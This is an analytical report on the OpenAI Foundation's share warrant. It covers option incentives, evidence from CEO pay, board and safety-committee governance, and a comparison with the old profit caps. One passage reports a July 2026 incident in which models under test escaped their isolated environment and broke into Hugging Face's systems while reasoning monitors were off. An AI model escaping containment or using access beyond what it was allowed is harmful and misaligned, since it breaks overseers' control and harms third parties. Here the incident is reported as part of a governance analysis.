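Sanders and Hambrick's data can't rule out that ambitious companies chose both the options and the bets. If the pattern is causal, the Foundation's ordinary shares offer some protection, because CEOs who owned a lot of stock had less lopsided results. At the November 2026 price, the option formula puts the warrant at 18% to 24% of the Foundation's holdings in the company. The comparison with the study is loose, because Sanders and Hambrick measured options as a share of yearly pay, not of total holdings.

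### Awards that pay only if the share price soars

Ordinary executive options start to pay as soon as the share price rises. The warrant has more in common with "mega grants", one-time awards of $100 million or more that often require the share price to multiply. *Swinging for the Fences* (Larcker, Seru and Tayan, 2026), which has the same title as the 2007 study, examined 40 of these awards to 28 CEOs between 2016 and 2022. About 63% of the awards had a performance trigger, usually an extremely demanding one. The paper compares them to call options with a strike price far above the current share price. Airbnb's 2020 award to its CEO, for example, came in ten blocks, with share-price targets from $125 to $485.

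Among the awards that had ended, the median CEO received 25% of the value that the company had estimated at the start, and five of 16 CEOs received nothing. The mean was 82%, because a few CEOs received far more. An option with a strike price far above the current share price, such as the warrant, should produce this pattern.

Shareholders did poorly as well. Over the life of the completed awards, the median company's share price fell by 27.5%, while the median rise in the S&P 500 over the same periods was 32.9%. The share price beat the index during only 13 of the 40 awards. This looks like Sanders and Hambrick's result on a larger scale, but Larcker and colleagues do not blame the contracts. Nobody knows how the companies would have done without the awards. Many were risky young firms, and among those with a trading history, the typical company had already trailed the index by 33 percentage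 points in the three years before the award.

Larcker and colleagues also warn that a distant target can stop motivating a CEO once he or she concludes that the share price won't reach it, and that the board then comes under pressure to replace the award with an easier one. If OpenAI's shares were stuck at three times their starting price in 2036, the Foundation would have a similar reason to ask for a lower strike, and it would be asking directors whom it appoints.

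### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

The nearest large precedent for the warrant is the award Tesla gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), the judgment on a shareholder's challenge to the award, describes options in twelve blocks, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. Musk earned a block when Tesla's market value crossed a threshold and the company also met a revenue or profit target. The thresholds ran from $100 billion to $650 billion, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024). Tesla was worth roughly $50 billion when it made the award, so the last block required its value to rise about 13-fold.

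Musk's holdings in Tesla were close in proportion to the Foundation's in OpenAI. He already owned 21.9% of Tesla and could earn options on a further 12%. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, and its tax filing implies a warrant on about 14%, assuming 50% volatility.

Tesla had met all the milestones by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, 2025). McCormick canceled the award in January 2024, and the Delaware Supreme Court overturned that decision in December 2025. One of McCormick's reasons was that Musk's existing stake already gave him an incentive to make Tesla grow (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Chancery Court Invalidates Elon Musk's $55.8 Billion Equity Compensation Package*, 2024). Before dilution, his 21.9% stake would gain about $131 billion from a $600 billion rise in Tesla's value, more than twice the value of the award. The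 same reasoning applies to the Foundation's warrant, since most of what the Foundation gains from growth comes from its ordinary shares.

Tesla's value grew more than tenfold in about five years while Musk, its most powerful shareholder, held the 2018 award, a contract of this kind, but we can't tell from this whether the contract contributed. Musk was already a bold manager before 2018, and Tesla's case is famous because the bet succeeded. Larcker and colleagues left it out of their sample, and the awards they did study are a better guide to what usually happens.

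Tesla's shareholders approved an even larger award in November 2025. Of the votes cast for or against it, 77% were in favor (Tesla, *Form 8-K*, 2025). The award consists of restricted stock instead of options. Musk could collect up to 12% of the company if its market value rose from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion, according to a press report that Tesla included in another filing. Reaching that value in ten years would take growth of about 24% a year, compared with 16.6% for the warrant when the Foundation received it.

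Musk's new award is too recent to provide evidence about behavior, but it requires him to meet other targets along with each market value (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). The top block requires $400 billion of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of yearly profit before interest, tax and some other costs. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the Foundation's warrant depends on the share price alone. A burst of enthusiasm for AI shares in October 2040 could make it pay out even if OpenAI's profits did not justify the price.

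### From CEOs to a charity

The best causal evidence indicates that options modestly increase risk-taking. When a CEO is given somewhat more ordinary options, the company's shares become somewhat more volatile, in large part because the company borrows more. The evidence on distant share-price targets is more dramatic but much less reliable, because no study has a good comparison group.

None of these studies involved a charity. A CEO keeps the money from an option, but the Foundation's directors can't keep the warrant's payoff. A CEO can also change a company's debts or spending within months. The Foundation chooses the company's directors and, through the SSC, can stop a release, but other people draw up the company's plans. Almost half of the effect Shue and Townsend measured came through debt, which the Foundation doesn't manage from day to day.

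The Foundation could be less cautious than a CEO because its money goes to grants instead of supporting a family. A CEO fears losing a job and most of the family's savings at the same time. If the Foundation's directors care only about the total good its grants do, they should mind a loss only as much as the lost grants matter. If every extra dollar did the same amount of good, they should be neutral about financial risk, like the holder in the earlier calculations. The faster the usefulness of extra money falls as the Foundation gets richer, the more cautious they should be.

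### How much good the last billion does

Mild risk aversion is enough to cancel the warrant's incentive to take risk. In the earlier choice between a company worth $6,000 for certain and an even chance of $12,000 or nothing, the gamble was worth $85 more to the Foundation on average. But the Foundation would no longer prefer the gamble if each doubling of its wealth made an extra dollar at least about 5% less useful. For the long shot, with its 10% chance of a $60,000 company, the threshold is about 6%.

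Raising volatility from 50% to 60% for the full fifteen years gives nearly the same result. A Foundation that kept all its shares until 2040 and had no other wealth would be indifferent to the increase if the value it placed on an extra dollar fell by about 5% with each doubling of its wealth. The threshold is this low because the wider range of outcomes also affects its much larger holding of ordinary shares. Under logarithmic preferences, the decline is 50% per doubling.

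A charity that funds its best opportunities first should find its later grants somewhat less valuable. By the time the warrant pays, the Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth more than $1.3 trillion if it had sold none, over fifty times its initial commitment to grants. The projects it would fund only with its second trillion are probably more than 5% less valuable than those it would fund with its first half-trillion.

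The Foundation's current pace of giving also suggests that money isn't its main constraint. The minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026 is less than half a percent of the value of its shares at the November price. This may be partly because the shares are hard to sell, or because a new grant-making organization needs time to hire people. Still, an extra $10 billion in share value would probably change little about what it funds next year.

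If the value of money to the Foundation did follow the logarithm of its wealth, the warrant would be worth far less to its mission than to a trader. A dollar received when the share price is ten times its starting level would do a tenth as much good as a dollar received at the starting price. At 50% volatility and average share returns of 10% to 15% a year, one warrant share would do as much good as 4 to 7 cents' worth of ordinary shares. Its value under the market formula is 37 cents, but nearly all of that comes from outcomes in which the Foundation is already extraordinarily rich.

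The usefulness of money may fall more slowly than that. Some projects, such as building the capacity to make vaccines for the whole world, achieve little until the funding is very large. A donor that provides a small part of a cause's funding can also treat each extra dollar as equally useful, because its gains and losses barely change the total. That is the usual argument for altruists to be neutral about financial risk. It fits a donor of $10,000 much better than a foundation with more than a trillion dollars, which would provide a large part of the funding for any cause it chose.

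The state of the world in 2040 matters too. If OpenAI's shares have risen more than tenfold, AI may have made medical research so productive that a dollar buys far more than it does now. Or governments and other AI investors may have become so rich that the Foundation's extra money replaces what they would have spent anyway. Both are realistic possibilities, and the first would make the extra money more valuable while the second would make it less so. On balance, I think the decline is well above 5% per doubling, but nobody has measured it at this scale.

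Diminishing usefulness also lowers the chance of catastrophe that the Foundation would accept in the earlier calculation. If each doubling of its wealth made an extra dollar about 30% less useful, the highest chance it would accept to avoid three months of tests would fall from 3.0% to 1.5% with its shares alone, and from 3.8% to 1.9% with the warrant as well. Both lower figures are still far above the 0.3% that makes sense when harm to the public is counted.

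This assumes that the Foundation's directors judge money by what it can do. A board can easily start to judge it by the size of the endowment instead. The accounts record the warrant at its estimated market value, which rises with volatility and doesn't depend on whether the last billion does any good. Directors who took pride in running the country's largest charity, and watched that figure from year to year, would have the risk neutrality that makes the warrant's convexity matter.

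## Who would act on the incentive, and what restrains them?

The warrant belongs to a charity, and four groups of people, with overlapping membership, could influence OpenAI's decisions to serve the charity's financial interest.

| Group | What it decides | What its members gain if the share price rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation board (11 directors) | Who sits on the company's board | Nothing from the Foundation's holdings, though some have business ties to OpenAI |
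| SSC (5 of the 11) | Whether a model may go out, and with what safeguards | As for the Foundation board |
| Company board (9 of the 11) | Strategy, budgets and who runs the company | As for the Foundation board |
| Management | Which models to build, how to test them and what to tell the boards | Often shares of their own, though Altman has none |

The head counts start from the ten Foundation directors whom Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026. All but Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The table assumes that nobody has left.

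Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. On paper, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but nine of the eleven people who would decide this would be voting on their own seats. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors probably understand the business better than outsiders would, but they also vote on the company's strategy after seeing the warrant valued at $26.8 billion in the charity's accounts.

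### What each of them stands to gain

Directors cannot personally profit from the warrant, because the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation, which Rob Wiblin read out on the 80,000 Hours podcast, bars its income and assets from ever benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. Directors who want the warrant to pay off must therefore want the grants it would fund, or want to run a bigger charity.

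Altman, unusually for a chief executive, has no equity in his company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports a Vanity Fair interview in which he discussed this and, when asked about a drop in the share price, said, "then it falls". Without shares, he loses no money directly when caution lowers the company's value. But according to Not For Private Gain, he has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. Suppliers benefit when OpenAI buys more, so these investments give him a financial interest in the company's expansion.

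Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors it listed, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. The list comes from an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, but the directors' jobs are public knowledge, and the OpenAI Foundation mentioned Vélez's and Vince's when it introduced them.

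These ties create different incentives from the warrant. A customer wants capable models early and at a low price, but it gains nothing from a higher OpenAI share price and suffers when a model misbehaves in its product. A data-center investor gains if AI companies keep buying computing power. These interests could make a director impatient with delays, but they don't grow with the share price in 2040, and none has the warrant's convex payoff. They are also less common on the SSC than on the full board, because D'Angelo is the only one of the six who sits on it.

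Christiano joined after Not For Private Gain drew up its list. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and former employees hold some of the company's shares. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he holds any.

Managers have the strongest personal stakes. Employees with shares gain from an ordinary rise in the share price, and they don't have to wait until 2040 to sell, as the staff share sale of October 2025 showed. An executive who expects to sell next year has a larger and more immediate interest in a successful release than any director has in the warrant. Executives don't vote on the SSC, but they decide much of the information its members see.

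### The mission-only rule

The main legal restraint on all these interests is the mission-only rule in the company's charter. Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the board decides how to weigh them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charter suspends that balancing for "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general set the same condition in a separate Statement of No Objection, which matches the California memorandum on nearly every point, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison.

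Read literally, the charter's rule bars company directors from considering the warrant. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its gain on its shares is a stockholder's pecuniary interest. Even if the warrant is something else, because its holder doesn't yet own the shares, the words "any other interest" cover it. A director who voted to release a model because it would bring the warrant closer to paying out would breach the charter.

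The rule's wording makes no exception for a stockholder that is a charity. It therefore gives little support to an argument a director might make, that counting the warrant is a way of counting the mission because the Foundation, unlike Microsoft, would spend the money on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Such an exception would also defeat much of the rule's purpose, because it would let directors consider the financial interest of the one shareholder that appoints the board.

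The argument is harder to dismiss for Kolter and Christiano, who are not company directors, because a company's charter normally governs only that company's board. As Foundation directors, they owe loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and the public it serves. Those duties don't forbid thinking about money, and they usually include looking after the charity's assets. A Foundation director could believe in good faith that $20 billion more for medical research outweighs a tiny added risk from a model. The memorandum is meant to prevent this by applying the mission-only standard to "all actions and decisions" of SSC members in that role. The Foundation is a party to the memorandum, so the attorney general could hold it to that wording even if the company's charter doesn't bind SSC members directly.

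The harder problem is proving a breach, because the rule bans a reason for acting, and a director who wants to release a model can nearly always offer a reason based on the mission. OpenAI's wording of the mission makes this easier. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noted that neither organization's mission now refers explicitly to safety, and concluded that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The OpenAI Charter partly fills the gap, since the company has to publish it as the principles by which it carries out the mission, and long-term safety is one of them. But most of the Charter's text, including the stop-and-assist commitment, is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't bind directors in the way the mission-only rule does.

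### Decisions the rule may not reach

OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". The meaning matters because many of a company's choices affect safety long before it decides whether to release a particular model.

The company's board could, for example, give the people who test models less computing power without making a decision about any one model. The SSC would then have less evidence when a new model reached it six months later. Under a broad reading of the rule, the testing budget would be a safety issue, but under a narrow one it would be ordinary business, in which the board may consider shareholders' financial interests.

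The company's board picks the chief executive and approves senior staff pay. If it gave these executives and staff large option grants, they would hold a second convex claim on the company, alongside the Foundation's warrant, and could keep the proceeds themselves. The memorandum requires a compensation committee of independent directors, but the board itself judges who counts as independent.

Fundraising can narrow the SSC's choices well before the committee makes them. The company needs revenue from new models to pay for the chips and data centers it has committed to. Although nobody would call a financing round a safety decision, after enough of them a six-month pause that the company could once have afforded could threaten its survival. The SSC would then have to choose between a risky release and a financial crisis.

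Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in 2025 for not explicitly covering lobbying. A successful campaign against a safety law would change what every AI developer has to do, including developers with no SSC. The warrant would give the Foundation a financial reason to tolerate such a campaign if the law threatened the company's growth.

The most important gap in the restraints may be the choice of company directors. The Foundation's board makes that choice, and its duties to the mission and the public still apply but don't entirely rule out considering money. A board that wanted the warrant to pay could appoint directors known for building companies quickly and let them choose the managers, with no need to interfere in a release. Because the warrant has fourteen years left, this slow method suits it better than pressure on any single decision, and it would be almost impossible to detect.

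On matters other than safety, the company's other investors have some protection against the Foundation. Whatever the warrant gained from extra risk would come at their expense. Delaware courts look closely at deals that give a controlling shareholder a benefit the others don't share, as they did with Musk's 2018 award at Tesla. It would be much harder to show that an ordinary strategic choice, such as building another data center, was a deal of that kind. This scrutiny also doesn't protect members of the public from risks that investors are willing to take.

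### The committee that can say no

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security, so the committee doesn't need to persuade the company's board. It can halt a release or demand safeguards. Its remit also covers "model development", so it extends to models that the company uses or tests internally. The exact limits are in a September 2024 board resolution and the contract, and OpenAI has published neither.

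Kolter may sit only on the Foundation's board, but he can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional material on the safety of AI and AGI. He therefore has this information without owing a duty to shareholders. The arrangement also protects his seat, because the company's shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board, while they can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

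Removing even a company director would be difficult. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% in the spring 2026 funding round. If the Foundation voted against a removal, the investors seeking it would need about six in seven of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. An SSC member removed from the company's board would also keep their seat on the SSC. Shareholders can therefore put pressure on a cautious director, but they can't take over the committee.

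OpenAI's history probably does more to deter an SSC member from fighting the company than the prospect of an uncertain warrant payment to the Foundation in 2040. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then took him back within days. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat. The directors who confronted management lost their positions although the law was on their side, and the present directors know it.

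The OpenAI Foundation added Christiano to its board and the SSC after Not For Private Gain's September report. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and he has evaluated frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He keeps his government post but will recuse himself there from everything that concerns OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If his appointment reflects what the Foundation wants from the SSC, it suggests more scrutiny, since a board trying to profit from the warrant would have had little reason to choose him.

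It is less clear that Christiano satisfies the attorneys general's condition. The memorandum required "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. OpenAI's page describes a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation alone. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, one of the shared directors had to give up a company seat, and appointing a newcomer doesn't meet the condition. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, Christiano qualifies, provided he joined in time. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments in general terms but didn't claim that it fulfilled this one.

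The difference affects how independent the two boards are of each other. With Christiano as an addition, nine directors still serve on both. On the SSC, assuming its four members of 2025 remain, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman sit on both boards, while Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's. If the committee decides by majority, the three shared directors can outvote the other two. If one of the three had given up their company seat instead, a majority of the committee would have had no duties to the company's shareholders.

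### Who supervises the Foundation

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors stray from their duties, so state attorneys general do much of the enforcement. Not For Private Gain interprets their power as covering the SSC, so they could intervene if it approved the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, including to increase the warrant's value. Senior managers at the company must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The office also receives the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

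The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A change to the warrant's terms is not on that list. If the share price stalled and the Foundation asked the company for a lower strike price, the memorandum would not require it to tell the attorney general beforehand, though general charity law would still apply. The attorneys general have probably seen the present terms, since they hired independent financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. But fairness here means that the nonprofit received enough money, so an adviser applying only that test would count a more valuable warrant as an improvement, even if it gave the Foundation a stronger incentive to take risks.

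Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer delivers with outside lawyers. An officer of the company therefore helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the company second, which is odd. The training also relies on directors noticing their own conflicts, and a shared director might be alert to investors' interests but never think of the charity's wealth as a bias.

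Shareholders can also enforce the company's public commitments, but they are unlikely to push for caution. Under Delaware law, only holders of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue over its balancing duty, and 2% of the company is worth $25 billion at the November 2026 valuation. If the company were listed, $2 million of shares would be enough, so a small investor who cared about safety could bring a case that only a handful of very large holders can bring today. The Foundation already holds far more than 2%, but its directors would mostly be suing themselves.

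Public reporting should help outsiders judge these incentives and restraints. The deadline for the company's first yearly mission report has passed. The company may have published it quietly, but no announcement had attracted attention by early December. The attorneys general can press for a late report, but they are elected officials, and the warrant will outlast several of their terms.

### The record so far

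The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 12 May 2026, he told the court that besides making two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up models many other times by asking questions or requesting data before a final review. He said the committee had met no pushback.

This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it counts against the idea that the warrant has made the committee passive. It leaves out how long the delays lasted, which models they affected and what OpenAI lost as a result. A committee that asks for two more weeks of tests in a booming market is giving up very little. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything management strongly opposed. Outsiders don't yet know how the committee would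 act if a delay threatened OpenAI's position.

The July 2026 security incident is evidence on the other side. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After a related server crash on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the break-in, and has acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

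The SSC's remit includes model development as well as review before release, so it could have had occasion to prevent this even though the models were unreleased. Early warnings had been accumulating since May, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about them. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is the right role for it, though it comes late.

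Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. All the SSC's members are part-time directors, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run grants. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its work on AI resilience, which according to OpenAI includes support for independent testing and stronger industry standards. That work is useful, but it is a grant program for the whole field and doesn't provide the SSC with analysts who can check what the company tells it.

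A lack of money can't explain the gap. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million. That is about half of the $41 million that the Foundation gave away in 2025, according to Slashdot, but at most 2% of what it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. The Foundation may not have to pay them, because the memorandum obliges the company to lend it staff, technology and other resources free of charge, and its board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. Borrowed employees would still have shares and careers at the company, so the SSC would do better to hire its own.

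The choice seems to have more to do with how OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation. Asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". A committee without its own staff depends on managers for information, so the managers' shares can influence its decisions even if no SSC member has ever considered the warrant.

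None of this shows that the warrant influenced a decision. Not For Private Gain raised the concern about the warrant in 2025, but its long account of the July incident and its causes does not link the incident to the warrant. Weak monitoring and competition with other laboratories explain the failures well enough, and companies with no warrant have had similar incidents. The record does show that the restraint most likely to fail is the committee's ability to learn of a problem in time, and the committee cannot apply the mission-only rule to a problem it doesn't know about.

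### A listing, and a proposal for limits

A stock market listing would change the pressures on everyone in the chain. In June 2026, Altman told staff that he expected one "within the next year" (The News International, *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year*, 2026). By September he was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and had moved the date to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

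Once the shares trade daily, directors will see within minutes how much each delay lowers the share price. Listed companies commonly pay their directors partly in shares. If OpenAI did so, nine members of the Foundation's board would have a personal stake in the price for the first time, unless they declined the shares.

On the other hand, the prospectus would have to describe who controls the company and how it pays its top people, and investors would want to know about the SSC's veto before buying. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special voting rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing. The company can't weaken those voting rights without the Foundation's written approval, and the attorney general would get 21 days' notice of any material reduction in them. The outcome would then depend on the directors who sit on both boards.

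Altman and Brockman have since proposed a different kind of restraint. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, they called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Binding limits would reduce the warrant's value, because they would remove some of the extraordinary outcomes in which it pays. Two of OpenAI's leaders proposed such limits, which is mild evidence that the Foundation's warrant isn't guiding management's decisions. The evidence is only mild because the proposal requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until its rivals agree, and because limits on everyone would also protect whichever company was already ahead. An agreement would still make the SSC's work easier, because a competitor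 under the same limit couldn't use a delay to pull ahead.

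## Would another form of payment have given the Foundation better incentives?

Before October 2025, the nonprofit had a right to the profits above investors' caps, which was something like a larger warrant. Under OpenAI's 2019 terms, first-round investors could make up to 100 times their money, as TechCrunch explained at the time. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid off its investors and employees.

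### The profit caps as a call option

A right to everything above a certain amount is a call option on the whole company, with that amount as the strike. The public learned the strike for OpenAI's nonprofit only through Elon Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared as an expert for Musk. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before everyone with a capped claim reached their limit, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's limit was $92 billion, on about $13 billion invested. The nonprofit had a capped claim too, because OpenAI treated the nonprofit's intellectual property as an investment of $60.8 million. Its limit was 100 times that, or $6.08 billion, which is 2.2% of the $275 billion.

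The limits were also due to grow by 20% a year starting in 2025, according to a footnote in a Microsoft memo reported by GeekWire. If the increase applied to every investor, as Schizer's testimony implies, the nonprofit's strike would have risen to $684 billion after five increases and to $4.2 trillion after fifteen.

The next table compares the Foundation's old claim with its current holdings at different company values in 2040. It assumes that OpenAI pays investors nothing before then, that holders of capped claims share the first $4.2 trillion in proportion to their caps, and that the company issues no other shares. The warrant covers 13% of the company, as the tax filing implies at 50% volatility.

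| Company's value in 2040 | Nonprofit under the profit caps | Foundation with 26% and the warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $0.02 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $0.09 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| $6 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5.9 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $25.9 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

The old claim was far more convex than the new one. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing below $4.2 trillion and every extra dollar above it. The new claim pays 26 cents on each dollar up to $5 trillion and about 35 cents after that.

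In the thousand-share company, the directors chose between a certain $6,000 and an even chance of $12,000 or nothing. With its shares and warrant, the Foundation would value the gamble 5.5% more than the steady plan. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would have received $133 from the steady plan and an average of $1,857 from the gamble, or 14 times as much. That claim put the nonprofit in the position of Jensen and Meckling's indebted owner, with the investors as lenders. Ten extra percentage points of volatility would have added about $70 billion to the value of the old claim, nearly seven times what they add to the warrant.

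The old claim also rewarded speed more directly. The first 20% increase in the limits alone added $55 billion to what investors could collect before the nonprofit, so once the company was worth well over the limits, paying investors off a year sooner would have saved the nonprofit a great deal. The warrant doesn't reward speed in this way, because it pays on one date and its strike doesn't grow.

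So anyone who objects to the warrant's incentives should object more strongly to the profit caps' incentives. The old structure did, however, have stronger legal restraints. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit then controlled the business at management level, and that its mission took priority over profit in every decision, not only those about safety and security.

### Was the warrant a fair exchange?

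OpenAI's public description gives no reason for choosing a tenfold rise or a fifteen-year term. One conjecture is that the warrant partly replaces the old claim on extreme success, since the amounts are similar. The warrant's strike corresponds to a company worth $5 trillion if OpenAI issues no more shares. The investors' limits would have reached $4.2 trillion after fifteen increases and $5.1 trillion after sixteen.

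Microsoft's stake at the recapitalization was worth about ten times its investment, so a further tenfold rise would bring its return to 100 times, the cap that the 2019 investors had. This match is weaker because Microsoft's own cap in 2023 was only about seven times its investment.

Even as a replacement, the warrant may be much too small. Mowshowitz calls the recapitalization a theft of more than $250 billion and thinks a case could be made for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the public had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" and that the warrant was not an adequate return. Both cite a promise by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world if the company succeeded.

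The option formula can test these claims. For a $500 billion company, at the same 4.5% interest rate as before, the old claim was worth the amounts below. The Foundation received about $157 billion in exchange for it, counting the warrant at $26.8 billion.

| Assumption about the old claim | Value of the old claim | Foundation's gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits stay at $275 billion, 50% volatility | $423 billion | −$266 billion |
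| Limits grow 20% a year, 40% volatility | $132 billion | +$25 billion |
| Limits grow 20% a year, 50% volatility | $207 billion | −$50 billion |
| Limits grow 20% a year, 60% volatility | $277 billion | −$120 billion |

Mowshowitz's lower figure is about right if the limits never grew. With the 20% increases, the loss at 50% volatility shrinks to around $50 billion, and the result hardly changes if the payout comes in 2030 or 2035 instead of 2040. The increases therefore matter more to this dispute than anything in the warrant. The inflation adjustments the memo also mentions, and the claims of anyone who invested after the 2023 agreement, would have reduced the nonprofit's claim further.

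This comparison assumes that the company would have been worth $500 billion with or without the caps. OpenAI argued in May 2025 that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies (Advisor Perspectives, *OpenAI can not have money both ways*, 2025). Bret Taylor testified that the new structure attracts a broader range of investment. If the company would have been worth less than about $410 billion with the caps, the Foundation is better off under the new structure, assuming 50% volatility.

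Mowshowitz argues persuasively that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on old ones, because Microsoft needed no further inducement for money it had invested years ago. But Microsoft had some bargaining power, and the nonprofit may not have been able to impose that outcome.

The company's growth since then has made the exchange more costly for the Foundation. If the company had grown just as fast with the old caps in place, the nonprofit's claim would now be worth roughly $545 billion, before allowing for new investors. The Foundation's shares and warrant are worth about $340 billion on the same assumptions.

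The critics base their case on the average outcome, which depends mostly on a few enormous successes. If the shares return 10% to 15% a year on average, with 50% volatility, the company has only a 7% to 13% chance of being worth more than $5.7 trillion in 2040. Below that value, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement. A charity that gets less use out of its second trillion dollars than its first would rather have 26% of an ordinary success than nearly all of an extraordinary one. For such a charity, the exchange may have been a good one even if it lost $50 billion on paper. Mowshowitz accepts that returns diminish but still holds that most of OpenAI's possible profits lie beyond $1 trillion.

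### Other payments worth $26.8 billion

The Foundation could have received the same value in other forms. The table compares them at the end of 2025, assuming 50% volatility. The second and third columns show gains from the payment alone, excluding the $1.4 billion that the Foundation's ordinary shares gain from a 1% rise. The last two columns show the Foundation's share of the whole company, including its 26% stake.

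| Payment | Gain from a 1% rise in the share price | Gain from ten more points of volatility | Share of the company after a 10-fold rise | Share after a 60-fold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual warrant | $0.40 billion | $10.6 billion | 26% | 33% |
| Ordinary shares | $0.27 billion | $0 | 31% | 31% |
| Cash | $0 | $0 | 26% | 26% |
| Warrant with the starting price as its strike | $0.32 billion | $2.1 billion | 30% | 30% |
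| The same, but with a payout that stops growing at ten times | $0.24 billion | −$5.9 billion | 34% | 27% |
| The actual warrant with a safety condition | $0.40 billion | $10.6 billion | 26% | 35% if met, 26% if not |

It would take roughly a 60-fold rise to reach the $30.9 trillion that the journalist Garrison Lovely derived from the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI.

The table's last column shows the argument for the actual warrant. For $26.8 billion, the Foundation can have either 5% of the company in ordinary shares or an option on about 13%. The option costs less per share because it pays nothing in most outcomes. If the company becomes vastly valuable, the option gives the public a larger share of it than ordinary shares of equal value would. But the same feature makes the payoff convex. Any contract that gives up money in ordinary outcomes to get more in extraordinary ones also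 makes its holder value a wider range of outcomes.

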